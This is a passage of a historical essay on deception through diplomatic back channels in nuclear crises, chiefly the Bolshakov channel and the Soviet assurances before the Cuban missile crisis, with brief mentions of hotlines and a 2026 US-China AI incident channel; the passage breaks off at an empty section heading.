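# Deliberate deception through diplomatic back channels in nuclear crises, and the case of AI crisis channels

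## What is a diplomatic back channel, and why use one in a nuclear crisis?

In the summer and early autumn of 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately assured President John F. Kennedy that he would put no offensive weapons in Cuba, while he was arranging to put nuclear missiles there. He sent these assurances through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer at the embassy in Washington, whom the president and his brother Robert, the attorney general, treated as a friend. In October, American reconnaissance photographs revealed the missiles, and the Kennedys concluded that Moscow had used Bolshakov to mislead them.

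A back channel is a private line of communication between governments that bypasses the normal diplomatic channels of embassies, foreign ministries and formal notes. Most research on back channels concerns peace talks, and the usual definitions reflect that. *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict* (Pruitt, 2008) defines the term as secret communication between the leaders of opposing groups with the aim of settling their conflict. *Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2006) compares back channels to black markets, with official bargaining conducted in secret alongside the acknowledged talks or instead of them. Both definitions assume that the two sides are trying to reach an agreement. Khrushchev's assurances about Cuba were not an offer, so the broader definition given first fits them better.

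Every back channel has a sender (the government that speaks) and a recipient (the government that receives the message), and most have a messenger, the person or office that carries it. Almost anyone can be a messenger. At the 1993 Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, Israel sent two university professors with close ties to its government to the first five rounds and did not send officials until the last seven. A messenger may also know less than the sender. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington in 1962, misled the Americans without knowing it because his own superiors had lied to him, according to an article in The Independent on his memoirs. He was an unwitting messenger, one who passes on a false statement believing it to be true.

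A hotline, unlike a back channel, is a standing, officially agreed link for urgent messages between governments. Both sides acknowledge that it exists, even if they keep the messages secret. The first, between Washington and Moscow, dates from 1963, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for urgent notices about AI incidents.

### Lies, misleading wording, bluffs and honest errors

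An assurance is a statement that the sender is not doing, or will not do, something the recipient fears. Deception is an attempt to make the recipient believe something the sender knows is false. The most direct way to deceive is to lie, which means stating the falsehood outright, but a careful sender can often get the same result with words it could defend afterwards.

Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of 26 October 1962 (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*) contains a good example of an ambiguous word that could be used to deceive. Khrushchev called Kennedy's conclusions about offensive weapons in Cuba "groundless", although both men knew about the missiles by then. He gave the example of a cannon, which is defensive when it guards a border and offensive when an army masses it to clear the way for infantry. By this reasoning, no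 missile could be offensive without troops behind it, not even one of 100 megatons. The argument came too late to hide anything. But some weeks earlier, a promise to send no "offensive" weapons could have misled a listener who took the word to cover any missile able to reach American cities, and the sender could later have fallen back on the narrower definition.

A bluff is a threat or promise that the sender does not intend to carry out. It is much harder to expose than a lie about facts, because aerial photographs cannot show intentions. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened President Lyndon Johnson with military action unless the fighting stopped within hours (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast and the fighting ended, so Kosygin's threat was never tested.

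Some statements made in good faith turn out to be false. In the same exchange, Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about an Israeli halt in Syria was "not borne out". In Miller's judgement, Johnson looked at times either uninformed or dissembling. If he was uninformed, he wasn't deceiving anybody, but Kosygin took the gap between American words and Israeli actions as a sign that Washington meant to confuse and deceive him, according to Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*. Governments also change their minds. In March 1979 the Soviet leadership debated Afghan requests for troops and refused them, as records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show. If Moscow had told Washington that spring that it would not send an army to Afghanistan, it would have been honest, even though it sent one in December.

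### What leaders gain from privacy, and what they give up

The obvious reason to use a back channel in a nuclear crisis is speed. A messenger with access to the president's brother skips the drafting and clearance that slow a formal note. Wanis-St. John observes that back-channel negotiators also tend to be closer to the top decision makers than ordinary diplomats are, so they can explore more options and commit sooner.

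Privacy also makes it easier to make concessions. A leader who concedes something in public looks weak to the adversary and to people at home, which pushes negotiators towards making speeches for their audiences. In private they can float an idea and withdraw it if the other side shows no interest, because everyone understands that binding decisions will be made later and elsewhere. Pruitt quotes the Norwegian diplomat Jan Egeland's estimate that the Oslo negotiators spent at least 90 per cent of their waking hours on real negotiation, while the official delegations in Washington spent almost all of their time blaming one another. Egeland helped organise the Oslo talks, so he was not a neutral judge, but the contrast is believable.

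If the talks leak, leaders can disown them by calling the report faulty or saying that the people involved had no authority. Deniability works only as long as both sides want it to. On 5 November 1962, the *Washington Post* ran a column by Joseph Alsop about a Soviet "plan for deception" that described the Bolshakov link without naming him. That day, Dobrynin told Moscow that only Robert Kennedy could have known some of the details (*Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry*, 1962). A government can also use deniability to disown a lie it told through a private messenger, just as it could disown a concession.

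Finally, a back channel lets leaders bypass their own officials. In a large delegation, someone has a reason to veto almost any concession. Henry Kissinger, as Richard Nixon's national security adviser, did not tell the secretary of state about his approaches to China and Russia, and he negotiated with the North Vietnamese in Paris without the American ambassador there.

A back channel leaves out the officials who would normally check its messages. A specialist who never sees a message cannot point out that it contradicts last month's intelligence. *Diplomatic Back Channels Were Once Seen as a Good Thing* (Usdin, 2018) counts more than 40 meetings between Robert Kennedy and Bolshakov in 15 months. Nobody knows the exact number, because most of the meetings never went into Kennedy's official calendar and he took no notes. Without notes, there was no way to compare what Bolshakov said in one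 month with what he had said in another. The FBI warned the Kennedy brothers that they were dealing with a professional intelligence officer, but they dismissed the warning. Pruitt has a different worry, that relying heavily on back channels produces flimsy agreements with too few people behind them, and he recommends taking time to build a broad coalition. That may rescue a peace process, but a crisis lasting days leaves little time for it.

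### Four ways a private message can mislead

The recipient of a back-channel message may end up believing something false for several reasons. The sender may have lied or chosen wording to mislead, the messenger may have distorted the message or exceeded instructions, the recipient may have misread it, or somebody may have forged it. Only the first is deception by the other government, but the others can look much the same to the recipient.

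A message is more likely to be distorted when it passes through more messengers. In the years before the Northern Ireland settlement of 1998, one channel between the republican leader Gerry Adams and the British government ran through John Hume, the head of a rival nationalist party, and then through officials of the Irish Republic, all of whom had their own interests. Some messengers have no mandate. Wanis-St. John notes that back-channel negotiators sometimes begin as freelancers, without the knowledge of the head of government they seem to speak for.

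An exchange during the Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it can be to tell what has gone wrong in a back channel. On 26 October 1962 Alexander Feklisov, the senior KGB officer in Washington, had lunch with John Scali, a reporter for ABC television. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had proposed a deal in which the Soviet Union would dismantle the missile bases under United Nations supervision and the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba. Secretary of State Dean Rusk drafted a favourable reply, cleared it with the president and sent Scali back with it. Feklisov gave Moscow much the same account, except that he said Scali had proposed the deal. Decades later Feklisov insisted that he had been trying to get information and had carried no message from Khrushchev, but Scali disputed this to his face.

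Whichever of them was right, the White House was certain that it had heard from Khrushchev, but Usdin finds no evidence that Khrushchev ever read Feklisov's report. The Soviet ambassador had refused to send it, and by the time it reached the Kremlin through the KGB, Khrushchev had already backed down. Meanwhile, American officials were angry and confused that his letters didn't mention the offer. On Usdin's account, the Soviet leadership had not made the offer, though the Americans could easily have taken its absence from the letters as bad faith.

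Forgery requires no decision by either government. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, discusses its newest form in *Beyond Accusation* (2026). Dong points out that a realistic video takes minutes to generate but days or weeks to verify forensically, and that two governments that distrust each other will tend to assume the worst in the meantime. Dong is writing about material that circulates in public, but the same delay in verification would matter if a fake message reached a leader privately.

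### Slow messages in October 1962, and the hotline of 1963

Official channels were slow in 1962, which gave leaders a good reason to look for others. A messenger brought Khrushchev's letter of 26 October to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the embassy had to translate it and cable it home. According to a note on the State Department's copy, published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the text went to the White House at 9:15 that evening. Moscow was seven hours ahead of Washington, so the letter took about eleven and a half hours. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its cables to a telegraph company's messenger. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes Dobrynin's recollection that the staff could only pray the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

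Two days later, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the Soviet government also broadcast his letter over Radio Moscow because it did not trust the normal route to be quick enough. American monitors, working with British partners, translated the broadcast and got it to the White House before the official version arrived, according to the CIA's *Message from Moscow*. Kennedy replied at once, explaining at the start that he was responding to the broadcast although "the official text has not yet reached me" (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

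Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had included a direct line in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and the Soviet Union had proposed something similar in July, but as an inseparable part of its own disarmament programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*. After the crisis, the United States offered the link on its own, in a working paper of 12 December 1962. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June. Each agreed to keep its end of the line working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The link opened on 30 August. It was a teletype, not the red telephone shown in films. Time magazine reported in spring 1963 that Kennedy felt a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war.

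The hotline cut delivery from hours to minutes. *Hot Line*, from The Liberty Incident, reports that Kosygin's first message to Johnson about the Arab-Israeli war left at 7:47 a.m. Washington time on 5 June 1967 and arrived at 7:59. The comparison slightly overstates the hotline's advantage, because Khrushchev's letter was long and the embassy had to translate it before sending it. An encrypted circuit between two known terminals also makes forgery harder and removes the go-between who might garble or invent a message, but it doesn't affect whether the sender is telling the truth.

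After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, for example, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline on a Friday to demand that Soviet troops withdraw, and he had an answer early on Saturday (UPI, 1979). The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote that the troops had come at the request of the Afghan government, which had asked repeatedly, most recently on 26 December (*Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting*, 1979, Wilson Center Digital Archive). The Afghan government did ask for troops many times, but Brezhnev left out that Soviet leaders had sent them to replace its head, Hafizullah Amin, whom they suspected of going over to the Americans. Soviet officials had already told Carter's ambassador that the Afghan government requested the troops, and Carter had rejected that claim in his own message (Carter, 1979).

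Speed can even make a false message harder to catch. Miller cites research finding that, during the 1967 exchange, leaders overlooked an important meeting between American and Soviet diplomats because news of it travelled through ordinary channels, which were slower than the hotline.

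## What did the Bolshakov channel tell the Kennedys?

Bolshakov's agency, the GRU, gave him cover as a journalist. Frank Holeman of the New York *Daily News* befriended him in the spring of 1951, when Bolshakov was in Washington as a reporter for TASS, the Soviet news agency. Usdin recounts that Richard Nixon later encouraged the friendship as vice president because it gave him a line to Moscow. When Bolshakov went home in 1955, he passed Holeman on to another GRU officer, and in 1958 Holeman and that officer carried messages between Nixon and Khrushchev during a dispute over West Berlin. Bolshakov returned in 1959 as the embassy's press attaché. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume VI* also lists him as an embassy counsellor and as editor in chief of *USSR* magazine.

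Holeman introduced Bolshakov, a Soviet officer, to Attorney General Robert Kennedy in May 1961. On the afternoon of 9 May the two men sat on a park bench near the Justice Department. Bolshakov later recalled, as quoted in Hot Air's *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017), that Kennedy told him Khrushchev's circle would probably welcome "truthful firsthand information" from him and would find a way to pass it on.

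Naftali (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings*, says that Bolshakov's reports on the Kennedys went directly to Khrushchev, but that Bolshakov was not the Kremlin's special envoy. What he told the Kennedys might therefore have come from Khrushchev, or it might only have been Bolshakov being sociable. He was on friendly terms with the family. Gateway to Russia quotes Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a small boy at the time, remembering push-up and rope-climbing contests between his father and Bolshakov, and how exciting it was to have a real Russian spy in the house.

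Sources differ on the number of meetings. Usdin reports more than 40, Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, more than a dozen, and Hot Air "dozens" over 18 months. History News Network reports more than forty "contacts", which may include more than face-to-face meetings. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Hansen's number seems to be a cautious minimum.

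### Vienna, Berlin and Thailand

The channel's first big job was preparing for the Vienna summit of June 1961, which went badly. According to *Five Hundred Days* (Naftali, 2001), President Kennedy tried to discuss the danger of miscalculation, and Khrushchev answered every time as if only Moscow were ever misunderstood. They also made little progress towards a nuclear test ban, which Kennedy particularly wanted. The Kennedys had not learned from a month of private talks what Khrushchev was going to say.

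In late October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point between West and East Berlin. Robert Kennedy said in a 1964 interview that he had asked Bolshakov to get the Soviet tanks out within 24 hours, and that they went. This is the channel's most famous success, but the evidence for it is mostly Kennedy's memory of a conversation he took no notes on. The tanks did leave, and some message probably went through. But Khrushchev had his own reasons to end a standoff that could have turned into a war by accident, so the timing doesn't show that a request from Washington moved him.

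The evidence about Thailand is better. President Kennedy sent about 5,000 troops there in May 1962, after communist forces attacked in neighbouring Laos. In mid-June Bolshakov brought Robert Kennedy a private appeal in Khrushchev's name, and the president agreed to withdraw the troops. Robert Kennedy described the meetings in a memorandum to the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that July. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, reports that on 30 October 1962 Robert Kennedy cited the episode as proof that his brother kept promises made only by word of mouth. He was careful to speak of "a certain number" of soldiers, because some were still there. Naftali and Zelikow (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings*, note that in late September the president had ordered American troops to stay in Thailand in case of trouble in Laos.

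The Thailand episode gave Khrushchev much more reason to trust Kennedy than it gave Kennedy to trust Khrushchev, who had asked for a favour and received it. Moscow did something Washington asked for only in the Berlin episode, if Robert Kennedy remembered it correctly. By the summer of 1962 the Kennedys knew that Bolshakov could get a request to the top of the Soviet government quickly, but they had hardly tested whether the statements he brought back were true.

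### The request about reconnaissance planes

On 7 July 1962, by Hansen's account, Khrushchev approved the plan to put missiles in Cuba. The missiles had to cross the Atlantic in merchant ships, and American aircraft regularly photographed Soviet merchant ships from low altitude. Later that month Khrushchev complained through Bolshakov that the flights were "harassment" and asked the president to stop them for the sake of better relations.

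Bolshakov went to the White House on 31 July. Usdin puts the meeting in August, but Naftali found the July date in the president's appointments diary. Kennedy had just installed a secret recording system and had taped nearly four hours of talk the day before, but he did not tape this meeting. Historians have found no American record of what he said, so the only account is the Soviet one. In that account, he offered to suspend the flights over Soviet merchant ships in return for a promise that Khrushchev would put the Berlin question "on ice" until after the congressional elections in November. In Usdin's version, Kennedy said he had already ordered the flights to stop. Naftali's conditional version seems more likely, because it explains what happened next. *The Presidential Recordings* also describes the offer as a trade in its chapter *Meeting with Llewellyn Thompson on Khrushchev*.

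Kennedy had good reason to worry about Berlin. That same month, Naftali reports, Khrushchev had warned the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and end Western rights of access to the city. He asked whether Kennedy would like the matter "brought to a head" before or after the elections. Kennedy therefore saw the complaint about the flights as a chance to get some quiet in Berlin. Khrushchev never gave the promise, and Kennedy did not suspend the flights.

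Hansen thinks the request was clearly meant to delay the discovery of the weapons. He infers this from the timing, but it is hard to think of a better explanation. Khrushchev may well have found the flights insulting too, and a partly sincere complaint makes a good cover. He also complained to Thompson, and again in a private letter to Kennedy on 28 September. The next day the president went over the letter with Thompson and Charles Bohlen, his two most experienced advisers on the Soviet Union. Thompson suggested that Soviet fighters might be harassing Western airliners on the way to Berlin because Moscow was annoyed about its ships, and he put it down to "the prestige factor". He had been in Moscow in July and probably knew nothing of Bolshakov's visit to the White House.

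If the request had worked, it would have been of more practical use to the Soviet Union than any of the denials that followed. It would have stopped the Americans from photographing deck cargo at sea, though not from flying over Cuba, where a U-2 photographed the missiles in October.

### When did Khrushchev's message arrive?

According to Usdin, Bolshakov flew to Russia the day after he saw the president. He briefed Khrushchev in person, and Khrushchev gave him an oral message to take back. In *A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Robert Kennedy describes receiving it from an unnamed "important official in the Soviet Embassy" who had just returned from Moscow. The message was that the president could be sure the Soviet Union would under no circumstances send surface-to-surface missiles to Cuba.

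Hansen dates the delivery to 17 October 1962, the day after Kennedy saw the photographs of the missile sites. If he is right, this message deceived nobody, because the Kennedys would already have known that it was false. They would have learned something about Khrushchev from it, but nothing about Cuba.

The date is probably wrong. Hansen took it from *Cuba on the Brink* (1993), by James Blight, Bruce Allyn and David Welch, but he quotes the message in the words of Robert Kennedy's memoir. The memoir places the message earlier, in "this same period" as a TASS statement of 11 September, and includes it among the assurances that turned out on 16 October to be "one gigantic fabric of lies". Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who drew on Soviet archives for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), date Bolshakov's meeting with Robert Kennedy to early October.

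The memoir is unreliable on exact dates. It puts the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House on Wednesday, 17 October, but Gromyko's own report and Hansen both put him there on Thursday the 18th. Dobrynin's cable of 5 November is better evidence, because he wrote it within weeks of the events and wasn't trying to sell a book. He reported that Bolshakov met Robert Kennedy immediately after returning from vacation and never again. Kennedy promised to arrange for Bolshakov to give the president the oral message in person, but did not arrange it.

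The cable gives no date for that meeting, but it rules out the compromise that Bolshakov delivered the message in early October and repeated it on the 17th. It also describes a newspaper column by Joseph Alsop, apparently sourced from Robert Kennedy, which complained that Moscow had used the Bolshakov link to deceive the president. That complaint would be strange if the message had arrived after the photographs revealed the missiles. Kennedy may have confused the dates in his anger, but this was less than three weeks after 17 October, and he was unlikely to forget which day he learned about the missiles. Delivery in early October fits this evidence better.

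Even then, the message could have misled anyone for less than two weeks, and it repeated what the Kennedys had already heard from other Soviet representatives. It added Khrushchev's personal assurance, sent through a man they liked.

The wording of the message is also uncertain. Robert Kennedy, writing some years later, reported an explicit promise about surface-to-surface missiles. Dobrynin's cable mentions the oral message without quoting it, and Usdin summarises what Bolshakov and the others conveyed as a claim that the arms shipments were defensive. An explicit promise about missiles would not have left Khrushchev the room for argument that "defensive" gave him.

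### The same denial from everyone else

Bolshakov's was one of at least seven Soviet assurances in six weeks. Hansen lists the others.

| Date in 1962 | Speaker and recipient | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Anatoly Dobrynin, Soviet ambassador, to Robert Kennedy | No surface-to-surface missiles or offensive weapons would go to Cuba |
| 6 September | Dobrynin to Theodore Sorensen, the president's special counsel | Military aid to Cuba was strictly defensive |
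| 7 September | Dobrynin to Adlai Stevenson, ambassador to the United Nations | The Soviet Union was supplying only defensive weapons |
| 11 September | TASS, in public | The Soviet Union neither needed nor intended to put offensive nuclear weapons in Cuba |
| 13 October | Dobrynin to Chester Bowles, a senior State Department official | Moscow had no intention of putting offensive weapons in Cuba |
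| 18 October | Gromyko to President Kennedy | Aid to Cuba served only its defence and its peaceful economy |

The first missiles came ashore at the port of Mariel on 8 September. When Dobrynin spoke to the three Americans earlier that week, none were on the island yet, so he was wrong only about the future. The statements made from 11 September on were also false about the present, if "offensive" meant what the Americans took it to mean.

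Sorensen's conversation also produced a promise from Khrushchev that the Soviet side would do nothing to complicate relations during the American election campaign. Robert Kennedy later told Dobrynin that this had greatly impressed his brother. The promise seemed to answer the request that the president had made through Bolshakov on 31 July. The president had no way of knowing that Khrushchev planned to reveal the missiles himself in November, after the election.

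### What Dobrynin and Bolshakov knew

Dobrynin later wrote that his superiors had lied to him, and the documents from 1962 support him. Late on 23 October, the day after the president announced the discovery of the missiles on television, Robert Kennedy went to the Soviet embassy and accused Dobrynin of deception. Each man reported the conversation to his own side. *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (Kennedy, 1962) records that Kennedy reminded Dobrynin he had said there were no long-range missiles in Cuba and that Moscow did not intend to place any there. Dobrynin interrupted to confirm that he had said it. He would have been unlikely to volunteer this to someone who had seen the photographs if he had known about the missiles.

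The Soviet version, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (Dobrynin, 1962), leaves that moment out. In it, Kennedy asks Dobrynin whether his government has told him about the missiles. Dobrynin avoids the question, asks why he should believe Kennedy's information, and points out that the president's speech mentioned only emplacements, not missiles. Kennedy immediately concludes that Dobrynin doesn't know, and Dobrynin replies that what his government tells him is its own business. Dobrynin was reporting to the people who had misled him, so he had little to gain from recording how thoroughly he had vouched for them.

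The secrecy of the operation supports the same conclusion. According to Hansen, the General Staff gave the early planning to just five officers, who avoided typists and had a colonel with good handwriting write out the proposal. Between May and October, nobody sent messages about the deployment by cable, even in code. The few people who knew about it carried everything by hand, so the embassy in Washington could not have learned of the deployment from its own cables.

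It is harder to establish whether Bolshakov knew about the missiles. He had met Khrushchev that summer, and he belonged to the intelligence arm of the General Staff, which was planning the operation. But the planners were secretive enough to send soldiers to the tropics with skis and felt boots so that they would think they were going to the Arctic, and they had no reason to confide in a man who was about to spend an afternoon with the president's brother. Historians generally treat Bolshakov, like Dobrynin, as an unwitting messenger. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker for Bolshakov because nobody caught him in an unguarded moment, as Robert Kennedy caught Dobrynin. Usdin's remark that Bolshakov was playing a part scripted in Moscow doesn't settle the question, since he could have known that his job was to charm the Kennedys without knowing about the missiles.

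An ignorant messenger helps the sender because he can't let the truth slip, and he sounds sincere because he is. But he is useless after the deception, as Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that night. Kennedy asked what the point would have been of using the confidential channel to raise the missiles with an ambassador who had never heard of them.

### Was "defensive" a lie?

Gromyko did know about the missiles, and he chose his words carefully when he met the president on 18 October. *Cable from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko on 18 October 1962 meeting* (Gromyko, 1962) records him saying that Soviet aid served exclusively to help Cuba's "defensive capacity" and the development of its peaceful economy, and that Soviet specialists were teaching Cubans to use "some defensive types of armaments". He said the Soviet government would never have become involved if things were otherwise.

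Most of this statement describes a purpose. If Moscow sent the missiles to deter an American invasion, they were there to defend Cuba, and Gromyko could tell himself that he had said nothing untrue. Khrushchev made the same argument a week later with his example of the cannon. The argument is weaker for the phrase "defensive types of armaments", which describes the weapons themselves. Gromyko could still reply that he meant only the weapons on which Cubans were training, and that Soviet crews would handle the missiles.

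But the president removed the ambiguity during the meeting by reading out his public statement of 4 September. It listed what the Americans had found in Cuba, mostly anti-aircraft missiles and torpedo boats, and said there was no evidence of "offensive ground-to-ground missiles" but that the gravest issues would arise if there were. Gromyko must then have known what the president meant by "offensive". By his own account, he answered that the Soviet government's statements, including the one he had just delivered, made its policy clear to the Americans. In Robert Kennedy's memoir, Gromyko goes further and assures the president that the Soviet Union would never place such missiles in Cuba. Robert Kennedy wasn't in the room and came by shortly afterwards, so Gromyko's version deserves more weight on the exact words, although he too had a reputation to protect.

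Gromyko deceived President Kennedy by either account. By his own, he misled the president without quite lying, and by Robert Kennedy's, he lied outright. Dobrynin's assurance of 4 September was much less guarded. If Robert Kennedy reported it accurately, Dobrynin said something plainly false about a type of missile, and he could say it comfortably only because he believed it.

### What the Kennedys held back

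The president was not candid with Gromyko either. Robert Kennedy writes that his brother decided only to listen, because he had not yet chosen a course of action and did not want to give Moscow the initiative. But according to Gromyko's cable, the president also told him that the Americans "take on trust" what the Soviet Union said about the arms it was supplying, although he had seen the photographs two days earlier. Both men said things they knew to be untrue, though Gromyko believed what the president told him.

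The Kennedys had for much longer been withholding a larger secret, their covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government. In April 1961, as a CIA-backed invasion by Cuban exiles collapsed at the Bay of Pigs, Robert Kennedy warned the president that if they did not want Russian missile bases in Cuba, they "had better decide now" what they would do to stop them (Chang and Kornbluh 1998). Later that year the administration began Operation Mongoose, a programme of sabotage and subversion, and Robert Kennedy became its most insistent backer. He was still pressing his people for results as the missile crisis began, according to *Close Shots*, The Moscow Times' review of Michael Dobbs's history of the crisis.

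While the United States ran a secret campaign to bring down the Cuban government, Robert Kennedy was meeting Bolshakov and encouraging him to send truthful information to Khrushchev. Without notes of the meetings, nobody can say whether they discussed Cuban exiles and saboteurs, or what Kennedy said if they did. On 18 October, President Kennedy told Gromyko several times that the United States had no intention of invading Cuba, and also said that no American threat had justified the Soviet arms. The first claim may well have been true of his own intentions. The second left out the secret campaign and depended on a narrow reading of "threat", much as Gromyko's assurance that the arms were "defensive" depended on a generous reading of that word.

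These omissions don't excuse the Soviet deception. Khrushchev had given specific assurances, and the president had relied on them when he took a public position during an election campaign. But Soviet leaders had reason to doubt the Kennedys' messages through Bolshakov before the Kennedys had reason to doubt theirs.

### The end of the channel

Robert Kennedy did not meet Bolshakov again after the crisis broke. According to a popular story, he used Bolshakov on 23 October to propose trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) calls the story wrong, and its judgment is supported by Soviet ambassador Dobrynin's statement that the two men had not met since Bolshakov's return. When Robert Kennedy wanted to talk to the Soviet side himself on the evening of 23 October, he went to Dobrynin.

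By 30 October Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had agreed to continue dealing directly with each other on the most important matters, without any intermediaries, so Bolshakov was now a messenger in name only. Kennedy admitted during their conversation that the missiles had brought suspicion "even into confidential channels of contact".

Alsop's column of 5 November ensured that Bolshakov could not resume his role as a back channel. It described his reception by Khrushchev that summer, the oral message and the meeting after his vacation. Alsop was a close friend of both Kennedys, and Dobrynin thought that Robert Kennedy might have ordered the article. If he did, he was exposing a channel he had already abandoned and putting the Kennedys' account of the betrayal on record while it was still news. Moscow soon recalled Bolshakov. The private link to the Kennedys passed to Dobrynin, who had delivered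 more of the false assurances than anyone else.

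## Why was the Soviet assurance believed, and what exposed it?

President Kennedy took the deception personally. His special counsel, Theodore Sorensen, later recalled that Kennedy had come to rely on Bolshakov for private word from Khrushchev and "was personally deceived" (Absher, 2009, *Mind-Sets and Missiles*). But the American intelligence agencies, which did not depend on Bolshakov, were just as wrong about Cuba. Their own reasons for thinking that Khrushchev would not send missiles there explain more of the surprise than his assurances do.

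### The estimate of 19 September 1962

On 19 September, eleven days after the first missiles came ashore, the US intelligence agencies sent the president a joint estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (CIA, 1962). They concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Castro's government from an American attack and knew that an offensive base might provoke one. They judged that medium-range missiles in Cuba would bring the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but that putting them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and far riskier than anything Soviet leaders had yet tried. They thought a submarine base was more likely.

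Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). His analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they looked at how cautiously the Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises. They assumed that Moscow understood how strongly Americans felt about Cuba, and concluded that Khrushchev would not risk putting missiles there. Kent wrote that they missed the decision to do so because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

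Kent does not list Soviet assurances among the analysts' reasons. The estimate's conclusions mention only one Soviet statement, the public one of 11 September, and only to say that people would take it as a sign that Castro was there to stay. Bolshakov probably delivered his message in early October (on the 6th, by Absher's account), too late to influence the estimate.

The argument from precedent seems to have rested on a mistake. The CIA's internal review, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), quotes the estimate as saying that the Soviet Union had not installed such missiles even in its satellite states. But according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Yesin, 2013), in 1959 it secretly stationed two batteries of medium-range nuclear missiles, with 12 launchers, in East Germany for six months. Viktor Yesin served in Cuba as a young missile officer and later became chief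 of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces. If the Americans had known about the East German deployment, missiles in Cuba would have seemed less unthinkable, though Cuba was still a much bigger gamble.

### John McCone's dissent

John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his analysts. By Absher's count, he warned the president four times between 10 and 23 August that the Soviet Union might put offensive missiles in Cuba. The SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles then arriving were expensive and weren't protecting airfields, so he concluded that they must be there to stop American aircraft from seeing something else.

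McCone then spent most of September on his honeymoon on the French Riviera, where he kept cabling his doubts to Washington. On 20 September, after reading the estimate's conclusions, he replied that Moscow might take unexpected risks to establish an offensive base in Cuba because the base would give it a very strong bargaining position elsewhere.

McCone's analysts wanted evidence. Absher, then a junior analyst in Kent's office, remembers that just before the estimate went out, Kent asked everyone at a meeting whether they agreed with McCone, and nobody did. Kent said they couldn't tell the president missiles were coming just because Khrushchev was a son of a bitch, since the president already knew that.

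McCone correctly predicted that the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba, but he expected them to arrive after the air defences were finished. Lehman notes that senior officials always discussed the danger on that assumption, so there still seemed to be time. But the first missiles reached Cuba while Soviet troops were still building anti-aircraft sites.

### Six weeks without photographs of western Cuba

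On 29 August, a U-2 high-altitude spy plane photographed anti-aircraft sites in western Cuba. No U-2 photographed that part of the island again until 14 October.

Much of the delay stems from a White House meeting on 10 September. On 30 August a U-2 had flown over the Soviet island of Sakhalin, and Moscow had protested. On 8 September the Chinese Nationalists had lost another over mainland China. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, did not want a third incident, especially over Cuba with congressional elections coming, so he objected to a CIA proposal for two long flights over the island. The group settled on four shorter flights, two of them over international waters, and the planners kept them all away from known SA-2 sites. Robert Kennedy, who wanted to do more, asked, "What's the matter, Dean, you chicken?", according to a history by the photographic analyst Dino Brugioni that Absher cites.

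Even the CIA's original plan would probably have missed the missiles, because it covered only the parts of Cuba that U-2s had not photographed on 29 August and 5 September. Nobody at the meeting saw an urgent need to photograph western Cuba again.

Clouds then delayed the shorter flights, which were not completed until 7 October. Lehman counts bad weather on 20 of the 26 days available. The flights found more anti-aircraft sites but no ballistic missiles, because their routes avoided the areas where the missiles were. Absher recalls that his colleagues wrongly assumed from the lack of reports that U-2s had been flying over Cuba and had found nothing.

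### How Operation Anadyr hid the missiles

The Soviet military named the deployment Operation Anadyr, after a river in the far north-east of Russia, to support the story that the troops were going to the Arctic. Ships' captains learned their real destination by opening a sealed envelope in mid-Atlantic with a KGB officer present. Crews shielded crated weapons from infrared photography with metal sheets and parked tractors and harvesters on deck. Hansen writes that soldiers below deck sat under covered hatches in temperatures of 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more. At the port of Mariel the Soviets built a wall around the unloading area, and they moved the missiles inland at night.

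These measures fooled few people about whether a military build-up was under way. American eavesdroppers noticed that the ships were declaring false destinations and too little cargo, and Absher says nobody he knew in Kent's office ever doubted the build-up. But the secrecy did help conceal whether the weapons included missiles that could reach American cities. The SA-2s helped conceal this too, because an untrained witness who saw a long object under canvas could easily mistake one kind of missile for another.

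### True reports from distrusted sources

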